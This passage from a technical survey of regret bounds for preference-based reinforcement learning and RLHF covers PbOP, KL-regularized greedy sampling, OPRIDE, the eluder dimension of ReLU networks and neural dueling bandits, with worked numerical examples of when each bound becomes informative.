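5. From the remaining policies, run the pair with the largest expected bonus, and ask which of the two trajectories the person prefers.

Earlier methods for ordinary reinforcement learning fit the transition model by predicting the optimistic value of the next state. Computing that value requires rewards, so PbOP instead uses whichever value function makes the plausible transition models' predictions differ most.

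Steps 4 and 5 together replace the optimistic choice. With high probability, π⋆ survives step 4. Any policy π that PbOP runs also survived, so its estimated probability of beating π⋆, plus the bonus, is at least 1/2. The estimate has some error, so the true probability can be below 1/2 by at most about twice the bonus of the pair (π, π⋆). PbOP can't identify π⋆ and may never run that pair, but step 5 picks the surviving pair with the largest bonus, so the pair it runs has a bonus at least as large. The regret is again at most a constant times a sum of widths on the data that the learner collects.

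Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret over K episodes of H steps is at most

Õ( √(d_P · H · K · log(N_P/δ)) + √(d_T · K · log(N_T/δ)) ).

Here d_P and d_T are the eluder dimensions of the transition and preference classes at scale 1/K, and N_P and N_T are their covering numbers at the same scale. Õ hides logarithmic factors. If both classes are linear, with p_P and p_T features, the bound becomes p_P√(HK) + p_T√K up to logarithmic factors.

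The bound becomes informative only after a very large number of episodes. For a linear preference function with 10 features, weight and feature vectors of length at most 1, and δ = 5%, we combined PbOP's β with the explicit formulas of Osband and Van Roy and approximated the log covering number by 10 log K. The resulting bound on the sum of preference widths drops below its trivial value of K only after about 45 million episodes. Loose constants may account for much of this, since the eluder bound alone was more than three times the length of the sequence we found by hand.

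A lower bound in the same paper limits how much a better analysis could improve the regret bound. For every algorithm, some linear problem forces regret of order (p_P + p_T)√K. The proof starts from a problem where the learner sees one success-or-failure label per trajectory. We can turn two such labels into a preference by choosing the successful trajectory, or flipping a coin if the labels match. An algorithm with very low regret on preferences would therefore also have very low regret on the label problem, for which the paper proves a lower bound directly. With 4,096 features, p_T√K is larger than K until K reaches about 17 million, so even the best algorithm may need millions of comparisons in the worst case. The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of √H in the transition term, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the upper bound is loose.

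If a person compares every pair among n trajectories in each episode, the preference term shrinks by a factor of √n for the same total number of trajectories. PbOP is impractical for general classes because steps 4 and 5 search over all history-dependent policies.

### Reward differences and the number of human queries

The bound for PbOP uses the eluder dimension of a class of preference functions, but a designer usually starts with a class of reward functions. Comparisons show only differences in reward between trajectories. Wang, Liu and Jin compare every new trajectory τ with one fixed trajectory τ₀, so the learner has to estimate r(τ) − r(τ₀). Trajectory rewards lie between 0 and H, and r(τ₀) is an unknown constant for each reward function r. The relevant class therefore contains every reward function shifted by every constant between −H and 0.

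For linear rewards the shift acts like one more feature, and the eluder dimension stays of order d up to logarithms. For a general class R, Wang, Liu and Jin prove only that

dim_E(shifted R, ε) ≤ O( H · dim_E(R, ε/2)^1.5 / ε ).

The number of human queries grows with the square of d̄, the eluder dimension of the shifted class. The interface queries the person only when the plausible rewards disagree, which happens for at most d̄ trajectories. For each of these, the person repeats the comparison with τ₀ about d̄/(α²g²) times, up to constants and logarithms, where α is the smallest slope of the link function and g is the error in the reward labels that the reinforcement learning algorithm can tolerate. The total is therefore of order d̄²/(α²g²).

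With H = 1, g = 0.1 and all hidden factors set to 1, a linear class with d̄ = 10 needs about 260,000 queries under the Bradley–Terry model. For a general class whose own eluder dimension is 10, the bound on the shifted class is about 630, and the number of queries rises to about a billion. This may overstate how many queries are actually needed, because the general inequality is only an upper bound.

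### Logarithmic regret under a KL penalty

The √K in these bounds comes from adding up widths. Language-model training usually includes a KL penalty in the objective, and the loss then depends on squared widths instead. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) weights the penalty by 1/η (τ in the earlier notation), so a small η means a strong penalty.

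Their algorithm, KL-UCB, fits a reward R̂ by least squares and adds a bonus b for uncertainty. It samples responses with probability proportional to the reference probability times exp(η(R̂ + b)). Previous analyses discarded the penalty at an early step and were left with a sum of bonuses. Zhao and colleagues keep it, which makes the objective smooth around its best policy, so that a small error in the reward causes only a second-order loss. If the optimistic reward is above the true reward everywhere, the shortfall in one round is at most

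η · E[(R̂ + b − R⋆)²] ≤ 4η · E[b²].

The sorted list of widths shows why this changes the rate. The k-th largest squared width is roughly 4βd/k, and summing 1/k over T rounds gives log T instead of √T. To account for the size of each surprise, Zhao and colleagues define the eluder dimension slightly differently, as the largest possible sum of squared, normalized disagreements over T rounds. The regret of KL-UCB is then of order

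η · d · log(N/δ),

up to logarithms in T, where N is the number of rewards in the class, or a covering number if the class is infinite. For tasks with H steps, the bound gains a factor of H².

This theorem assumes that the learner sees numerical rewards, though Zhao and colleagues say it extends readily to preferences. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) analyzes comparisons directly and proves regret of order log T without an exploration bonus. The algorithm fits a reward by maximum likelihood, samples one response from the KL-penalized policy for that reward and another from the reference policy, and obtains a preference between them. It explores through the randomness that the penalty preserves in the first policy.

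Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, show that the bound for this algorithm doesn't need the eluder dimension at all. For rewards between 0 and 1 under the Bradley–Terry model, they prove regret of order

η · e^(2η) · log T · log(N·T/δ).

The proof uses the fact that the probabilities any two policies the algorithm might consider assign to the same response differ by at most a factor of e^(2η). The average error under the next policy is therefore at most e^(2η) times the average error under past policies. After t rounds, the squared error under the new policy is of order e^(2η) · log(N·T/δ)/t, and summing over rounds gives the extra log T.

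The penalty determines whether this improves on exploration with bonuses. Wang, Hong and Wang also give an optimistic algorithm for comparisons whose regret is, up to logarithms, the smaller of η·d and √(d·T). With T = 100,000 and an eluder dimension of 1,000, the greedy bound is better only while η is below about 2.2. At that value, training can raise the odds of the best response relative to the worst by at most a factor of 9, so the policy has to stay close to the reference. At η = 20, the greedy bound is useless because e^(2η) is about 2 × 10¹⁷.

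The paper's experiment with numerical rewards shows the same crossover. In a problem with three contexts, three actions and five candidate rewards, greedy sampling had lower regret than KL-UCB for small and moderate η, but KL-UCB did better as η grew further. The problem is too small to test what happens with a rich reward class.

All of these logarithmic bounds measure regret against the best KL-penalized policy. A learner can reach that policy quickly and still be far from the highest possible reward if the penalty is strong.

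### Several imperfect sources of preferences

The bounds so far assume that every label comes from one fixed preference function. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) let M sources, such as annotators or reward models, judge the same pair in each episode. Each source can deviate from the true preference probability, but its absolute deviations over K episodes can total at most a budget ω.

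Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons on which the plausible models disagree most, so that a few biased labels can't shift the fit very far. It compares each trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy and plans optimistically. With high probability, the regret is at most

Õ( √(d_T · K · log(N_T/δ)/M) + ω(d_T + d_P) + √(d_P · H · K · log(N_P/δ)) + H·K·ε ),

where d_T, d_P, N_T and N_P are now the eluder dimensions and covering numbers for differences between functions in each class. The last term comes from keeping only a sample of past data, to accuracy ε. Extra sources reduce the first term because their independent errors average out. They don't help with learning the transitions, since all M sources look at the same two trajectories.

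Some dependence on ω is unavoidable. Suppose there are two actions, and the better one beats the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/K. If every source answers at random, its total deviation stays within the budget, and the labels don't reveal which action is better. The learner then loses about ω/2 on average for at least one choice of the better action. Shi and colleagues prove a general lower bound of order max{√(K/M), ω}.

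An optimistic algorithm that ignores the bias can do much worse, with regret of order ω√K on some problems. For example, with 10,000 episodes and four sources, √(K/M) is 50. If the budget ω is also 50, the average deviation is at most half a percentage point per comparison, but ω√K is 5,000.

The budget is also the main weakness of the result for human feedback. If annotators have a stable bias of 5 percentage points, ω is 0.05K, which grows with the data. The ω(d_T + d_P) term then reaches K once the eluder dimensions add up to 20, even before counting hidden factors.

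### OPRIDE and ten queries

A learner can also explore within a fixed collection of unlabeled trajectories by choosing which pairs to show a person. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, analyze an algorithm that first finds the policies that could be optimal under some plausible reward. It then picks the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain and asks about one trajectory from each. After K queries on a dataset of size N, the expected suboptimality is at most of order

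√( C† · log(N|Q||Π|) / (N(1 − γ)²) ) + √( κ · d · log(K|ΔR|) / (K(1 − γ)) ).

The first term is the error from the offline data. C† is a coverage coefficient, |Q| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate value functions and policies, and γ is the discount factor, which gives less weight to later rewards. The second term is the error from having few preferences. In this term, d is the eluder dimension of ΔR, the class of differences in return (total discounted reward), and κ measures how nonlinear the link function is. A large unlabeled dataset reduces only the first term.

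Yang and colleagues test a version that replaces the confidence set with several reward networks trained on resampled comparisons, each with its own value function. It selects the two trajectories whose estimated difference in value differs most across these functions. It also lowers the discount factor wherever the value estimates vary widely, which limits the effect of overestimated rewards.

Each method had ten queries per task. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, OPRIDE averaged a normalized score of 65.3. The best of the four other methods, which chooses queries by how informative they are about the reward, scored 57.0. On six AntMaze navigation tasks, the scores were 56.8 and 52.8.

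An ablation on seven Meta-World tasks isolates the choice of queries, with the discount adjustment kept in place:

| How the method chooses queries | Average score over seven tasks |
|---|---|
| At random | 58 |
| Largest disagreement about reward | 57 |
| Largest disagreement about differences in value (OPRIDE) | 83 |

Most of the gain came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping, on which OPRIDE scored almost 80 and the other two rules scored below 30. The results support the idea behind optimistic exploration, that a learner needs to resolve only the uncertainty that affects which policy is best.

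They don't test the theorem, however, because the paper doesn't estimate d for its reward networks, and the networks' disagreement need not match the width of any confidence set. Yang and colleagues argue that optimal value functions often have a much smaller eluder dimension than rewards, but their bound still uses the dimension of return differences.

Some of the scores also depend little on the preferences. When Yang and colleagues set every reward to zero, the same offline training method scored 57.5 on the object-pushing task, compared with 59.1 for OPRIDE and 1.8 to 30.7 for the other preference-based methods. On sweeping, zero rewards scored 29.0 and OPRIDE scored 78.5, so the ten comparisons helped considerably there.

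## Eluder dimension of neural networks

The regret bound for OPRIDE contains the eluder dimension of the class of reward networks, but Yang and colleagues don't give its value. The dimension is finite at any fixed accuracy if the networks have bounded weights. But it can grow exponentially with the number of input features, even for networks with one hidden unit, and the regret bound is then vacuous for any dataset people could collect.

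### One ReLU unit is enough

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes max(0, z), so it leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, study rewards that consist of a single such unit,

f(x) = max(0, θ · x + b),

where the input x has d features and length at most 1, and ‖θ‖² + b² is at most R².

Let R = 1 and let the accuracy ε be just below 0.025. For any point u on the unit sphere, the reward ½ · max(0, u · x − 0.95) is 0.025 at u and zero at every point of the sphere more than about 18 degrees away from u. If we pack the sphere with as many points as possible whose pairwise inner products are at most 0.95, each point's ReLU unit is zero at all the other points.

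Suppose the true reward is zero everywhere, and the learner has tried a million of these points. For any untried point, the zero reward and the unit centered on that point both fit the data perfectly, but they differ by 0.025 at that point. Every untried point is therefore independent of all the earlier ones, so the eluder dimension is at least the number of points in the packing.

To see how many points fit, keep adding them until there is no room for another. Every point on the sphere is then within 18 degrees of a chosen one, so the caps around the chosen points cover the sphere. In 20 dimensions, each cap takes up about one part in 43 billion of the surface, so the packing has at least 43 billion points. The general bound of Li and colleagues is slightly lower:

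dim_E(F, ε) ≥ (R/4ε)^(d/2), for ε below R/4.

With R = 1 and ε = 0.025, this gives 10^10 for d = 20 and 10^2048 for d = 4,096. The bound holds in both cases, although its proof relies on a packing estimate for solid balls, which overstates how many points fit on a sphere when ε is very small. Dong, Yang and Ma (2022), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved a lower bound of order ε^(−(d−1)), which is also exponential in d.

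The same class has a small log covering number. With 4,096 features, a reward has only 4,097 parameters, and the log covering number at ε = 0.025 is below 20,000. As in the example with one favorite among 1,000 responses, typical rewards are easy to predict, but it is hard to find the one small region where the reward is positive.

### The number of texts as a ceiling

The eluder dimension cannot exceed the number of possible inputs, which is finite for a language model. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens gives 256,000^1,000, or about 10^5408, possible texts of 1,000 tokens. If the inputs are pairs of texts, the bound is the square of that number.

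With the eluder dimension at this ceiling, the online regret bound is unusable because it becomes informative only after more than 10^5408 episodes. A learner could get a similar guarantee by treating every text as a separate option and trying them one at a time, so the bound doesn't benefit from the network's ability to generalize.

Li and colleagues also prove that, under their version of the definition, the eluder dimension is less than the number of functions in the class. This bound doesn't help either, because nine billion weights of 16 bits each allow up to about 10^(43 billion) functions, far more than the number of texts.

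If inputs and weights are real numbers, neither count applies, but a finite covering number still keeps the dimension finite. Each input in an eluder sequence comes with a pair of rewards that disagree there by more than ε. Take a cover of the class at scale 0.07ε, and group the pairs by the cover elements closest to their two members. If a group held three pairs, the last of them would also disagree by at least 0.72ε on the two inputs that belong to the other pairs. The sum of those two squared disagreements would be more than ε², which the definition does not allow. Each group therefore holds at most two pairs, and

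dim_E(F, ε) ≤ 2 · N_cov(0.07ε)².

The same argument works if the sequence uses a scale larger than ε. The radius of a confidence set grows only with the logarithm of the covering number, but this bound on the eluder dimension grows with the square of the covering number. Growth of this kind does occur for the packed ReLU units, because both their number and the covering number are exponential in d.

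### Fixed features and increasing activations

The eluder dimension is much smaller for a class in which every function has the form

f(x) = σ(w_f · φ(x)),

with one feature map φ and one activation σ shared by the whole class. Only the weight vector w_f differs from one function to another. Li and colleagues call the smallest number of features for which this is possible the σ-rank, a generalized form of matrix rank. If the slope of σ is always between μ and L, with μ above zero, and R now bounds the length of w_f, then the earlier bound for increasing link functions applies with the rank as the number of features, and the eluder dimension is at most of order

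rank · (L/μ)² · log(RL/ε).

When the activation's slope has a positive lower limit μ, two functions that nearly agree on an input must also have close values of w_f · φ(x) inside the activation. Each observation therefore constrains the weights much as it would in a linear model. For a ReLU, μ is zero, and an output of zero shows only that the value inside the activation was not positive. The single-unit class has a σ-rank of at most d + 1, but its eluder dimension is exponential in d, so the condition on the slope is necessary.

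For a linear head on 4,096 frozen features, the ratio L/μ is 1. With R = 1, ε = 0.025 and the explicit constants in a later restatement of the theorem, the bound is about 205,000. A leaky ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and a small slope for negative ones. If the small slope is 0.01, the bound for one leaky unit is 10,000 times larger, about 2 billion, which is still far below 10^2048. The theorem also covers polynomials of fixed degree if we treat each monomial as a feature. With 4,096 inputs, there are about 8.4 million monomials of degree two.

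Leaky ReLUs offer no protection once a network has a hidden layer. If the small slope is a, then

leaky(z) + a · leaky(−z) = (1 − a²) · max(0, z),

so two leaky units add up to an ordinary ReLU. Dong and colleagues use this to extend their lower bound to two-layer leaky networks, and they conjecture that deeper networks have the same problem with a wider range of activations.

Full fine-tuning also violates the other half of the condition, that all functions in the class share a feature map, because updating the backbone makes the features φ(x) depend on the weights. Neural-tangent-kernel analyses recover a fixed map by assuming that the weights stay close to their initial values.

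A low rank is sufficient for a small eluder dimension but not necessary. Li and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which multiply some subset of d inputs, each equal to +1 or −1. For 40 inputs, the σ-rank is at least about a million for every increasing activation, but the eluder dimension is at most 40. If we write the inputs as bits, a parity function is linear in arithmetic modulo 2. Its values on two inputs determine its value on their sum, so the learner can be uncertain about a new input only if it isn't a sum of earlier ones. Li (2025) similarly concludes in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that guarantees based on a version of the dimension defined on policies extend well beyond linear and generalized linear models. A restricted class of networks could therefore have a small eluder dimension even though no fixed set of features describes it.

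The class of all weight settings for a transformer has no such restriction. In the last feed-forward step, each hidden unit takes the inner product of a token's vector with a trainable weight vector and applies an activation. In a simplified transformer with ReLU units and no normalization after this step, two weight settings that differ only in one of these units give rewards that differ only by that unit's contribution. If a pool of texts has vectors at this step with length 1 and pairwise inner products of at most 0.95, the packing argument shows that the eluder dimension is at least the number of texts in the pool. With larger weights, the same bound holds for texts whose vectors are closer together, because a steeper unit can still separate them.

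None of the papers discussed here bounds or measures the eluder dimension of transformers specifically, or of networks as trained in practice. Such a result may not exist, and it would be hard to obtain. A computer search can establish a lower bound by finding pairs of weight settings that agree on earlier texts and disagree on the next. An upper bound would require ruling out every such pair, including those with weight settings that training would never reach.

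### Learning when the eluder dimension is large

The large eluder dimension of the single-ReLU class reflects a real difficulty in finding high-reward inputs. Dong and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm needs on the order of ε^(−(d−2)) trials to find a nearly optimal input, even if each trial reveals the exact reward. Almost every trial returns zero, which rules out only the few units that would have been active at that input.

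Dong and colleagues also show that optimistic algorithms can fail even when the true reward is linear. In their example, the learner searches among two-layer networks of width d, which include linear rewards with an extra bump somewhere on the sphere. An optimistic learner keeps testing places where an undiscovered bump could raise the reward above the linear part's maximum, and it needs exponentially many trials. A learner that assumed linearity from the start could determine the reward from d exact measurements in independent directions.

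For other classes, the learner can avoid needing so many trials by choosing them better. Suppose the reward depends on one of 4,096 features with weight 1, and the learner doesn't know which. If it tests the features one at a time, each can surprise it until only one is left, so the eluder dimension is at least 4,095. But if each trial uses an input that contains half of the remaining features, whether the reward is zero shows which half contains the right one, so 12 trials are enough. Dong and colleagues describe this method for rewards that depend on a few features.

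The shortcut depends on exact rewards. An input of length 1 that contains 2,048 features equally has only about 0.022 of each, so the learner must detect a reward of that size. Dong and colleagues prove that, when standard Gaussian noise is added to the reward, every algorithm needs a number of trials proportional to d on this problem. Human comparisons are noisy too, so the example doesn't show that a dozen comparisons would be enough for a preference learner.

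The eluder dimension also counts uncertainty that doesn't affect which response is best. Suppose we know that one response has reward 1, and that each of 1,000 others has an unknown reward between 0 and 0.5. None of these 1,000 rewards can be predicted from the others, so the eluder dimension is at least 1,000. But an optimistic learner picks the best response immediately and has no regret.

*A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2023) defines a dissimilarity dimension that leaves out surprises like these. It is defined over pairs of a possible reward function and an option that would be good enough if that function were true. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of such pairs in which each option has almost the same, clearly inferior value under all the later functions. In the example with 1,001 responses, only the known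 best response can qualify, and it is never inferior, so the dimension is 1.

Brukhim and colleagues prove that the dissimilarity dimension never exceeds the eluder dimension, and that it can be far smaller. They bound the regret over T rounds by

1 + 12 · D^1.25 · √(C · T),

where D is the dissimilarity dimension and C is a limit on the squared error over past rounds, which can grow with the logarithm of the covering number. Their basic algorithm repeatedly picks the function and option that best fit past rewards, among those whose predicted reward reaches a target level. For the packed ReLU units, the dissimilarity dimension is still exponential, because each unit is zero at every point but its own. That has to be so, since no algorithm can learn the class quickly.

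### Low-rank preferences

A preference model that allows cycles shows how the eluder dimension can miss structure that a learner could use. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, assume that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = μ(φ₁ᵀ Θ φ₂),

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the feature vectors of the two responses and μ is now a link function, such as the logistic function. The d × d matrix Θ changes sign when we swap its rows and columns, so swapping the responses turns a probability p into 1 − p. It has rank at most 2r, which makes the logarithm of the covering number of order d · r. With 4,096 features and r = 1, about 8,000 numbers describe the whole matrix.

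The eluder dimension is of order d² regardless of r. For a linear link, Lee and colleagues prove that it is at least

(d(d − 1)/2) · log₄(S/(√3 · ε)),

where S limits the sum of the singular values of Θ. The factor d(d − 1)/2 is about 8.4 million for 4,096 features. To get a long sequence, compare a response that has only feature i with one that has only feature j. The result depends on one entry of Θ and its mirror image. A matrix that is zero everywhere else has rank 2, so it belongs to the class even when r = 1. Every pair of features can therefore surprise the learner, whatever the earlier comparisons showed.

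An algorithm can still use the low rank. Lee and colleagues analyze one that collects comparisons with a fixed exploring policy, fits Θ with a penalty that favors low rank, and then keeps the resulting policy. Its regret over T rounds is of order √(η · r · T)/C_min², where 1/η is the strength of the penalty on the policy and C_min measures how well the exploring policy covers the direction it covers least.

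This bound depends on the number of features d indirectly, through C_min. For feature vectors of length at most 1, C_min is at most 1/d, so the factor 1/C_min² is at least d². The theorem also requires T to be at least of order d · r/C_min⁴. For 4,096 features and r = 1, that is at least about 10^18 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

For a KL penalty, the same paper derives an eluder-based bound of order e^η · d³ · r, up to logarithms, for the greedy algorithm of *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. At η = 1, this bound is smaller than the low-rank bound wherever the low-rank theorem applies, ignoring constants and logarithms. The low-rank algorithm has the better guarantee only at larger η, where e^η is large. The example proves that the eluder dimension does not account for low rank, but the guarantee based on low rank is not yet better in general.

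### Predicting well along the path

Optimistic proofs require every reward function that fits past data to predict the next trial accurately. Dong and colleagues require only that an online learner, which makes one prediction at a time, predict accurately on the inputs it encounters.

Sequential Rademacher complexity measures how hard a function class is to learn online. Suppose an adversary chooses T inputs one at a time, and a fair coin flip gives each input a sign of +1 or −1. The adversary can see earlier flips when choosing later inputs. After the last flip, we pick the function in the class whose losses, multiplied by the signs, have the largest sum. The complexity is the average of this sum over the coin flips, for the adversary that makes it largest. If it grows like √T, some online learner has a total loss within order √T of the best function in the class. For two-layer networks,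 the complexity is polynomial in the input dimension and the size of the weights, even though the eluder dimension is exponential in the input dimension.

Good predictions alone don't make a learner explore. In the packed ReLU class, a learner that predicts zero everywhere is wrong only in the small region around the reward, which it may never visit. Dong and colleagues therefore settle for a local optimum. Their algorithm, ViOlin, has the following steps:

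1. An online learner maintains a distribution over reward models.
2. ViOlin picks the action with the highest average predicted reward.
3. It observes the reward of this action, and tries small changes to the previous action to measure how the reward slopes and curves there in random directions.
4. It trains the online learner to predict these slopes and curvatures as well as the rewards.

If the last action was not close to a local maximum, a model with accurate slopes and curvatures predicts that some other action is better. Choosing the action with the highest prediction improves the true reward, up to the model's error. For two-layer networks with smooth activations, the regret bound against approximate local maxima is of order T^(3/4)/ε², up to logarithms, where T is the number of rounds and ε is the largest slope that still counts as flat. With ε = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, this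 bound is smaller than the trivial bound of T only after about 100 million rounds, even if all the hidden factors equal 1.

ViOlin's regret is also measured against the worst approximate local maximum. In the single-ReLU problem, the reward is zero and flat almost everywhere, so almost any action counts as a local maximum and meets the guarantee. The guarantee is stronger when every local maximum is global, for example when the activation is convex and increasing and all the output weights are negative. The regret against the best action is then of order T^(7/8). ViOlin also needs exact rewards, which human comparisons don't provide, and actions it can change by tiny amounts, which text responses don't allow.

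### Localizing the eluder dimension

Another approach keeps the optimistic algorithm and changes only the analysis. For the logistic function, the factor (L/μ)² in the eluder bound grows quickly with the range of the rewards. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) prove in *Eluder dimension* that some such growth is unavoidable. For inputs of length at most 1 and a weight vector of length at most S, the eluder dimension of logistic models can grow exponentially in S.

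The constants make this lower bound much weaker in practice than it sounds. For S of at least 4, it equals

((d − 1)/4b) · exp(b/4300),

where b is the smaller of d − 1 and S rounded down. With 4,096 features, the expression never exceeds about 260. The exponential growth only takes over when both S and d are in the thousands, and it takes values above 50,000 for the bound to exceed d.

Bakhtiari and colleagues measure disagreement by excess loss, which is how much worse a candidate predicts on average than the true function. In their definition, an input is independent at threshold ω if some candidate has a total excess loss of at most ω on the earlier inputs and more than ω on the new one. The localized eluder dimension uses only thresholds up to a cap σ. For logistic models, this dimension is of order d · log(1 + S²/ε), with no exponential factor, if σ is below a small constant times e^(−S).

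The proof then accounts for large errors separately. Candidates far from the truth lose likelihood quickly, so the learner can follow them in only a limited number of rounds. This moves the factor e^S from the main term of the regret bound, which grows like √n over n rounds, to a term that grows only with logarithms of n. The main term also shrinks when the best option has a low average cost. The separate term can still be large when rewards vary widely, since e^S is about 22,000 at S = 10.

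These results cover generalized linear models, which include a linear head on frozen features but not a network with trainable hidden layers. Lowering the cap would not help with the packed ReLU units, because it would exclude only large thresholds, and the packed sequences are longest when the threshold is small.

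## Neural dueling bandits and the neural tangent kernel

A network with trainable hidden layers can still behave like a linear model if training barely changes its weights. Very wide networks can be trained this way, which lets researchers reuse the regret proofs for linear rewards. The resulting guarantees avoid the exponential eluder dimension, but they require networks far wider than anyone could build.

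### Gradients as fixed features

Let h(x; θ) be the reward that a network with weights θ gives to input x, which describes a prompt and a response together. Near the initial weights θ₀,

h(x; θ) ≈ h(x; θ₀) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀),

where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, taken at θ₀. The right-hand side is linear in θ, with g(x) as its features. The neural tangent kernel of two inputs is the inner product of their gradients, usually divided by the width m. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at the other.

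For a network with one hidden layer, Σⱼ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ · x), the gradient with respect to wⱼ is aⱼx if unit j is active at x, and zero otherwise. The initial weights determine which units are active at each input, and the linear approximation keeps them fixed. ReLU networks have exponential eluder dimension because a unit can be turned toward any untried response, which the approximation doesn't allow.

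The approximation is accurate only if the weights stay close to θ₀. In a wide network, tiny changes to many weights can add up to a large change in the output. Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, also penalize movement directly. After t comparisons, they minimize

−(1/m) · Σₛ log σ(h(xₛ⁺; θ) − h(xₛ⁻; θ)) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where xₛ⁺ is the preferred option in round s and xₛ⁻ is the other one. Dividing the log-likelihood by m makes the penalty relatively stronger in wider networks.

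The theory uses initial weights θ₀ for which the network outputs zero everywhere, so the loss starts at t · log 2/m. The minimum loss can't be higher than that, so the minimizer is at most √(2t · log 2/(mλ)) from θ₀. With t = 1,000 comparisons and λ = 1, this limit is 5.3 at width m = 50 and about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ at width m = 10⁴².

Realizability is a weaker assumption than it might seem with fixed features, because the theorem only concerns TK inputs, from T rounds with K options each. Let H be the kernel matrix of these inputs. If H is invertible and the network is wide enough, some weight vector θ_f makes the linear model match the true reward f on all of them. Verma and colleagues show that the scaled distance √m · ‖θ_f − θ₀‖ is at most √(2fᵀH⁻¹f), where f here stands for the list of true rewards, and they assume that this bound is at most a constant B.

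B is large when the reward differs sharply between inputs that are similar under the kernel. Suppose two answers each have kernel value 1 with themselves and 0.99 with each other. B can be as small as 1.4 if both have reward 1, but it must be at least 10 if only one does and the other has reward 0 because it names the wrong person.

### Effective dimension and information gain

For a pair of options, let z be the difference between their gradients divided by √m. After comparing pairs with differences z₁, …, z_t, the learner forms the matrix

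V = λκ · I + Σₛ zₛzₛᵀ,

where κ is the same measure of the logistic curve's flatness as in the offline bounds. The uncertainty about a new pair is

σ(x, x′)² = λκ · zᵀV⁻¹z.

Before any comparisons, σ is the length of z. If z has length 1, n comparisons with the same z reduce σ² to λκ/(λκ + n). Comparisons in directions perpendicular to z leave σ² unchanged.

Each new comparison multiplies det V by 1 + zᵀV⁻¹z, so every uncertain comparison increases log det V noticeably. The information gain is half of the total increase. If we draw the reward function from a Gaussian process with this kernel, the information gain measures how much we learn about that function from noisy observations at z₁, …, z_t with noise variance λκ.

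For functions defined by a kernel, information gain and eluder dimension measure essentially the same thing. Suppose the weight vectors have length at most S, and replace λκ in V by ε²/(4S²). If an input is ε-independent of the earlier ones, then zᵀV⁻¹z exceeds 1/2, so adding the input multiplies the determinant of V by more than 1.5. So a long eluder sequence requires a large information gain. Conversely, the eluder dimension is, up to constants, the number of well-chosen observations after which no other observation can add more than a fixed amount of information.

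Verma and colleagues define the effective dimension as

d̃ = log det(I + H′/(λκ)),

where H′ is the sum of zzᵀ over every pair of options in every round, including pairs that nobody compares. For example, suppose each round has five options, every z has length 1, the differences are spread evenly over ten directions, and λκ = 1. Then d̃ is 10 · log(1 + T), or about 69 after 1,000 rounds. The number of weights in the network doesn't appear.

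### How the algorithm picks two options

Verma and colleagues propose two algorithms. NDB-UCB uses upper confidence bounds, and NDB-TS uses Thompson sampling, another name for posterior sampling. Each round has the following steps:

1. Train the network on all past comparisons.
2. Choose the first option, x₁, greedily as the one with the highest predicted reward.
3. In NDB-UCB, choose as the second option, x₂, the one with the highest value of h(x) + νσ(x, x₁). In NDB-TS, draw a random value for each option from a normal distribution with mean h(x) − h(x₁) and standard deviation νσ(x, x₁), and choose the option with the highest draw.
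4. Ask a person which of the two is better.

The bonus in step 3 favors options that differ from x₁ in ways past comparisons haven't tested. The learner evaluates only K − 1 pairs per round instead of all K(K − 1)/2. If both steps pick the same option, the algorithm leaves that round out of the training data.

The paper's first theorem states that, for a wide enough network, with probability at least 1 − δ,

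|[f(x) − f(x′)] − [h(x) − h(x′)]| ≤ νσ(x, x′) + a term that shrinks with width,

for every pair of options on offer in every round. The multiplier is

ν = [κ√(d̃ + 2 log(1/δ)) + B√(λκ) + 1] / √(λκ).

This theorem bounds the error on each pair separately, unlike the likelihood confidence set. Verma and colleagues suggest using it to judge the quality of reward models in RLHF. However, it covers only the options offered during the T rounds, and a newly trained policy may generate responses that were not among them.

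The regret proof for NDB-UCB is short if we ignore the width term. Let x⋆ be the best option. By the theorem, x⋆ beats x₁ by at most h(x⋆) − h(x₁) + νσ(x⋆, x₁). Since x₂ maximizes this expression over all options, the bound is at most h(x₂) − h(x₁) + νσ(x₂, x₁). Since x₁ has the highest predicted reward, h(x₂) − h(x₁) is at most zero, so the bound is at most νσ(x₂, x₁). Applying the theorem again shows that x⋆ beats x₂ by at most 2νσ(x₂, x₁). The average of the two shortfalls is therefore at most 1.5 · νσ(x₂, x₁).

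The determinant argument limits the sum of the squared uncertainties to 2c₀λκ · d̃, where c₀ is the largest squared length of z. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

regret ≤ 1.5 · [κ√(d̃ + 2 log(1/δ)) + B√(λκ) + 1] · √(2c₀ · T · d̃) + 1.

NDB-TS has a bound of the same order. The main term grows like κ · d̃ · √T, so the bound on average regret goes to zero only if d̃ grows more slowly than √T.

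The theorem assumes rewards between −1 and 1, so κ is about 9.5 and regret cannot exceed 2T. In the ten-direction example with B = c₀ = 1 and δ = 5%, the bound falls below 2T only after about 2.4 million comparisons. The calculation assumes that the effective dimension grows only logarithmically and that the network is already wide enough.

### The required width

The proof needs the linear approximation's errors to stay small even when summed over all rounds. Verma and colleagues bound the error on one input by a multiple of m^(−1/6) · t^(4/3). Summing over T rounds gives m^(−1/6) · T^(7/3), which stays below a constant only if m is at least of order T¹⁴.

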